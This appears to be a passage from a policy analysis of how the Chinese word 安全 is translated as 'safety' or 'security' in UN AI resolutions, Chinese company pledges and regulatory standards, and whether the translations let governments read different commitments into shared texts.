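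Dictionaries, glossaries and collections of translated sentences show that Chinese, Russian and Spanish each have one word that covers both "safety" and "security". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of a draft Chinese AI law. In a footnote, the translator explained that 安全 can mean either and that the English word would vary "on a case-by-case basis". In Article 4, for example, the state "assures the safety" of AI, but "security" would have been just as correct.

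A side-by-side comparison of the language versions of resolution 78/265 shows that they differ, most seriously over "the standard of" AI systems in paragraph 2, though mostly for reasons unrelated to 安全.

Showing that the translations let governments read different commitments would take evidence of how governments act. If a ministry ordered chatbots to refuse questions about a protest, citing the Chinese text of resolution 78/265, which it said requires AI to be 安全, that would be fairly good evidence unless the English text would have served equally well. It might have, since English-speaking governments also restrict things in the name of "security". And if the ministry had given the same order before the General Assembly adopted the resolution, the translation could not explain it.

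Speeches could also be evidence. When the Assembly adopts a text, delegates sometimes explain how their governments understand it, especially if they have doubts about a phrase but don't want to ask for a vote.

### What analysts have claimed

Analysts writing about this in English have mostly discussed Chinese. The Center for AI Policy noted in February 2025 that Chinese uses one word for safety and security, "including in discussions of AI", but its concern was Britain's renamed AI Security Institute, which would now deal only with harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud. The group compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about the pilot. It did not discuss any UN resolution or summit declaration, or suggest that China had exploited the word.

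Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, came closer to suggesting this in the summer of 2025. Colville warned against assuming that Chinese officials use 人工智能安全, the usual Chinese for "AI safety", to mean what Western researchers mean by the English term. Colville was responding to several people who saw Chinese and Western views converging, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. In Colville's summary, Sheehan argues that the term is ambiguous in Chinese policy documents and has started to include international concerns, especially about AI as a threat to human existence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had said more simply that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

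Colville's main evidence was a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions, covering every language the service supports, and update the questions at least monthly. The tests cover 31 主要安全风险, "main safety and security risks". Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including threats to national unity and social stability, though some of the other risks are familiar in other countries. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, tests whether a model recognises that campaigning for human rights can threaten state power. Companies cannot legally launch a model in China until it meets the administration's standards.

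Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the Chinese government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended a few and offered similar praise.

This is good evidence of what Chinese regulators want from 安全 at home. It does not show that a translation changed an international commitment, since Colville discussed neither the UN resolutions nor the summit declarations. The chatbots also gave their evasive answers in English. The rules would have had the same effect if Chinese regulators had written them in English under the heading "security risks".

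Sheehan stressed that 安全 now includes more of the dangers that worry foreign researchers, and Colville stressed that political control still has priority. Both could be right. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese research bodies that represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that some of its members test models for answers that could damage China's national image, and also for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Chinese speakers can call both kinds of test 安全 tests.

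MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful. MIRI, an American institute that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, collected Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation and included the Bletchley Declaration among its evidence. It quoted a Chinese statement of October 2023 on AI "development, security, and governance" and another of July 2025 calling for a "safety governance framework". The Chinese word was very probably 安全 both times, but someone who compared the two statements in English might conclude that China had moved from security to safety.

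Readers of the English can see a policy difference that the translators created and that doesn't appear in the Chinese, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

Chinese writers on global governance tend to raise another subject, development. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a new stage of governance with "equal emphasis on development and security". According to the report, AI will serve shared development only if countries can take part fairly in governance and obtain the technology at an affordable price. The English version also mentions "safety governance", so its translators, like CSET's, used both "safety" and "security".

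The table shows how closely these analysts' subjects match the shared texts.

| Author | Main subject | Multilateral texts |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Britain's renamed institute | None |
| China Media Project | Chinese standards and chatbots | None |
| Sheehan, as Colville reports him | Chinese policy documents | None |
| Singer and colleagues | A Chinese network that deals with foreign institutes | AI summits, as background |
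| MIRI | Chinese statements on governance | The Bletchley Declaration, in English |
| Fudan University | Global AI governance | Governance in general |

Several of these papers support the claim that one word covers two ideas. Their evidence about Chinese domestic policy also makes it plausible that officials in Beijing understand AI safety differently from officials in London. But they would need to connect that difference to a clause in a shared text to show that the translation is responsible.

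### The company pledge of December 2024

Colville and Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, disagreed about a pledge that seventeen Chinese companies had signed. The pledge is called the 人工智能安全承诺 in Chinese, and its English text is in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and two state-owned telephone companies. DeepSeek also signed, apparently as "DeepQuest", a fair translation of its Chinese name but not the name it uses abroad.

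The companies promised to set up teams to manage risks, test models before release, protect data, protect the computers that run AI systems, disclose the limits of their models, and research risks from the most advanced systems. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), saw a "strong similarity" to the promises of AI companies elsewhere. He described a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in China and the United States when their governments had made little progress towards an agreement.

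Colville doubted that the consensus was very deep. Colville argued that the standards of March 2025 were a fair guide to what the companies meant by "AI safety and security", because ten of the seventeen had contributed to them. Colville noted the pledge's Chinese title and that English phrase, but did not compare the two texts line by line.

The English text offers some support for both views. Apart from a general promise to keep AI "people-centered", the companies wrote little that a foreign developer would find unusual, and nothing about socialist values or national unity. They promised to prevent "unauthorized outputs", but in a passage about leaks of private data. The political requirements come from the regulator's standards, so a company could keep every promise in the pledge and still have to censor its chatbot to get permission to launch it.

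A newer version, with complete texts in Chinese and English, allows a closer comparison of the languages. In July 2025 the association presented CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) in Shanghai. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, led the work and based it on the 2024 pledge. The table compares phrases from the new Chinese text with the English of both years.

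| Chinese, 2025 | English, 2024 | English, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 安全承诺, in the title | Safety Commitments | Security and Safety Commitments |
| 安全团队, "anquan teams" | safety teams | security and safety teams |
| 模型安全测试, "model anquan testing" | safety and security testing | security and safety testing |
| 安全治理, "anquan governance", commitment I | safety governance | safety, security and governance |
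| 安全治理, commitment V | safety and security governance | safety and security governance |
| 数据安全, "data anquan" | data security | data security |
| 基础设施安全, "infrastructure anquan" | infrastructure security | infrastructure security |

The translators always rendered 安全 as "security" when it referred to data and infrastructure, where the context suggests protection against intruders. They usually wrote both "safety" and "security" when it referred to companies' teams and the testing of models. This is a sensible way to translate a broad word, and it gives foreign readers a fuller idea of the meaning than "safety" alone.

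The translators were less careful about the order of the nouns. "Safety" came first in 2024 and "security" usually came first in 2025, but "safety" still comes first in commitments V and VI of the 2025 text. The English title gained the word "Security", while the Chinese kept 安全承诺. A change of translator would explain these differences just as well as the shift towards national security that an analyst reading only the English might see. In commitment I, the translators also rendered "anquan governance" as three separate things, "safety, security and governance".

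The promises also changed. In 2024 the companies wanted to assess "security risks" that included bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in advanced systems. An English-speaking engineer would have described most of these as safety risks. In 2025 the companies dropped those examples and promised instead to assess how people might misuse (滥用) advanced AI.

The British government had made a similar change five months earlier, when it excluded bias from its institute's work, but it marked the change by replacing "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. The Chinese companies did not need to change their noun, because it was broad enough to cover both the old emphasis and the new one. Its breadth did not cause the change, but it meant that a reader had to look at the examples to notice.

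The pledge is only indirect evidence for the claim about governments, because companies wrote it for themselves and signed it, and it does not implement a UN resolution or a summit declaration. But it shows how Chinese institutions translate 安全 when they control both versions. Most often they used both "safety" and "security", rather than choosing "safety" to reassure foreigners and keeping "security" for readers at home.

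### What delegates said when the Assembly adopted the resolutions

The American delegation negotiated resolution 78/265 for several months with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba (Lederer, 2024, *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is*). Any of those countries could have asked what "secure" meant, but in the United Nations summary of the Assembly's meeting on 21 March 2024, only the American ambassador speaks about the AI text.

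The ambassadors of the Bahamas, Japan, Morocco, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom joined the American ambassador at a news conference afterwards and welcomed the resolution as an important step for all countries. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki* (Yamazaki, 2024) described "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" as something Japan had already been working towards. This makes it less likely that Japanese officials meant to weaken the English commitment when they translated "secure" with a word for peace of mind in the Seoul ministers' statement.

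China joined the sponsors of the March resolution "at the last minute", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The Chinese analysts in Global Times' *Cooperation among major countries important to AI devt as UNGA adopts landmark AI resolution* (2024) saw China's support as a sign of its responsible attitude and commitment to "true multilateralism". They did not explain how China understood the three adjectives.

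The only real trace of the Chinese wording comes from the adoption of resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024, when China's representative introduced the text. According to the UN's *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, a summary of the day's meetings, he stressed that AI systems should help to protect human rights and "should be reliable and trustworthy". This reads like a back-translation of the UN's Chinese phrase, which has "reliable" in place of "secure", with the first adjective left out.

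The ambassador may have spoken Chinese and used the UN's phrase, which an interpreter would naturally have translated as "safe, reliable and trustworthy" and which could then have been shortened in the summary. But "reliable" also occurs in the English definition a few words later, so he may have been quoting that. Either way, the remark is poor evidence of a weaker commitment, because China had submitted the English text with "safe" and "secure" in it, and the same summary reports that the Assembly wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy".

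Governments objected to wording and raised other complaints that day, but the summary records no such complaint about the AI resolution. In a debate on the "responsibility to protect" (the idea that governments must protect people from genocide and similar crimes), Cuba's representative denied that it was a principle of international law and called it a mere "notion". He also objected to the expression "atrocity crimes". Brazil's representative urged the UN not to multiply "imprecise concepts". Russia's representative complained about the treatment of Russian athletes before the adoption of an uncontroversial resolution on fair play in sport.

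The UN writes these summaries for journalists and does not treat them as official records, so a brief remark could be missing. A government might also have kept its understanding private. Still, if China or another country had wanted its own reading on record, it could easily have stated it then.

When China's ambassador, Fu Cong, compared the two resolutions, he talked about their scope. He told reporters that the American text was "more general" and the Chinese one was about "capacity building", and he thanked the United States for its positive role, ABC News reported. He was willing to disagree with Washington, but he did so over money, strongly criticising a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese technology.

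### Later Chinese documents

In an October 2024 speech to the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, the Chinese delegation used resolution 78/311 to introduce a Chinese plan for helping other countries with AI, which China had presented at the UN two weeks earlier. The plan has "five visions" and "ten actions" on subjects such as infrastructure, training, data and 安全治理, "anquan governance". China used the resolution as support for aid to developing countries, which the Assembly had asked for in all six languages. The delegation did not rely on the Chinese word for "safe" to justify anything that would surprise an English reader.

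Chinese officials also cite China's own texts. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* in September 2024, after both resolutions. It said the framework was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. The English version has "Safety" in its title, but its first principle combines a shared vision of "security" with equal emphasis on development and security.

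A second version followed in 2025, again in Chinese and English. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* quotes an official of China's national computer emergency response centre, who connected the new version with cooperation "under multilateral mechanisms". In the English account, the official wanted AI development to be "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" instead of repeating the UN's three adjectives, which would have fit naturally there. "Controllable" might mean that people can switch a system off or that the state can supervise it, and the English word is no clearer on this than any Chinese one.

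In November 2025 a UN commission asked for contributions on science and technology "in the age of AI". The Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) opens with the Chinese text of the 2023 initiative, including its 安全观 ("anquan outlook"). China can evidently present its own view of security to a UN body under its own name, so it has little need to hide that view in the translation of an American resolution.

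The dates also make it less likely that the translations were the cause. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration issued rules for generative AI. According to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*, the rules gave equal importance to "development and security" and prohibited content that incites subversion or damages the national image. They came more than three months before Bletchley and eight months before resolution 78/265, the General Assembly's first on AI. Work on the standards that Colville described had also begun before that resolution, by February 2024.

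Chinese regulators therefore had a political understanding of 安全 before there was a shared text they could misread. They could still later cite a UN resolution to support it, and the Chinese wording would make the citation look natural. But the documents here show no government using one language version to justify a measure that the other versions would exclude.

### How well the replies hold up

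Delegates negotiate in English, which is one reason to doubt that the translations let governments read different commitments. It also explains well why the versions do not reflect national interests. China itself submitted the English draft of General Assembly resolution 78/311, and a Chinese diplomat who took part in the talks on resolution 78/265 knew that the English had "secure" where the Chinese draft has "reliable".

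Negotiating in English makes a deliberate misreading less likely, but it does little to prevent an innocent one by someone who took no part in the negotiations, such as a city official who knows only the Chinese text.

Another reply is that context usually shows which sense is meant. This works well for compounds such as 数据安全 ("data anquan"), which nobody reads as mainly about accidents and which the translators of the company pledge rendered without trouble. It also works where the drafters described the danger, as they did at Bletchley with "intentional misuse".

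The disputed phrase, 人工智能安全, doesn't by itself show whether "safety" or "security" is meant. The pledge's translators used "safety", "safety and security" and "security and safety" for much the same idea, and CSET's translator had to choose for each sentence. "AI safety" is similarly ambiguous in English, since many English speakers include misuse in it. In either language, a list of the dangers is more useful to readers than a choice between the two nouns.

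People also point out that governments that use the same word for safety and security still disagree. Among Spanish-speaking countries, which use *seguridad* for both, Argentina, Chile, Peru and Spain sponsored the American draft in March, while Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela sponsored the Chinese draft in June. Equatorial Guinea was the only Spanish-speaking country to sponsor both. Chinese and Russian also each have one noun for both ideas, but China sponsored the March resolution and Russia did not.

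English-speaking governments have changed their positions with no translation involved, as when the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. Alliances, elections and commercial interests explain these differences much better than vocabulary does.

This reply refutes the view that a shared word produces a shared policy, or that two words prevent confusion. But a vague word could still make an existing disagreement harder to notice, as it did when the Chinese companies replaced bias with misuse. The main disagreement about China is fairly open, though. In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026), people in the industry argued that Chinese companies reduce risks in their own way and that foreigners should not judge them through a "Western lens".

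The last reply is that the words are indeed broad, but that this is an advantage. Diplomats often leave a phrase vague so that governments with different aims can support it, as the British did with "territories" in resolution 242. A Chinese official who cares about stability and a British one who worries about losing control of AI can both support 安全 AI. If they had to define the term first, they might never get to discuss tests for dangerous chemicals.

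CnAISDA's name is a small example of how flexible wording can help an organisation address different audiences. In Chinese it is a research network for AI "development and 安全", while in English it is an association for AI "safety and development". Singer and colleagues explain that its founders wanted a body that could talk to foreign safety institutes and also fit China's domestic politics, where economic growth comes first. Each name puts first what its readers are likely to care about most. But this difference comes mainly from word order, and would have been possible even if Chinese had separate words for safety and security.

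It is plausible but unproven that the translations let governments read different commitments into the UN resolutions. China's late decision to sponsor the March text might suggest that something had made it easier to accept. The Chinese translation existed by then, and Chinese officials are comfortable with the phrase 安全、可靠. But Chinese diplomats had spent months with the English text, and its long definition of the three adjectives was broad enough for a government to find something it liked in any of the six languages.
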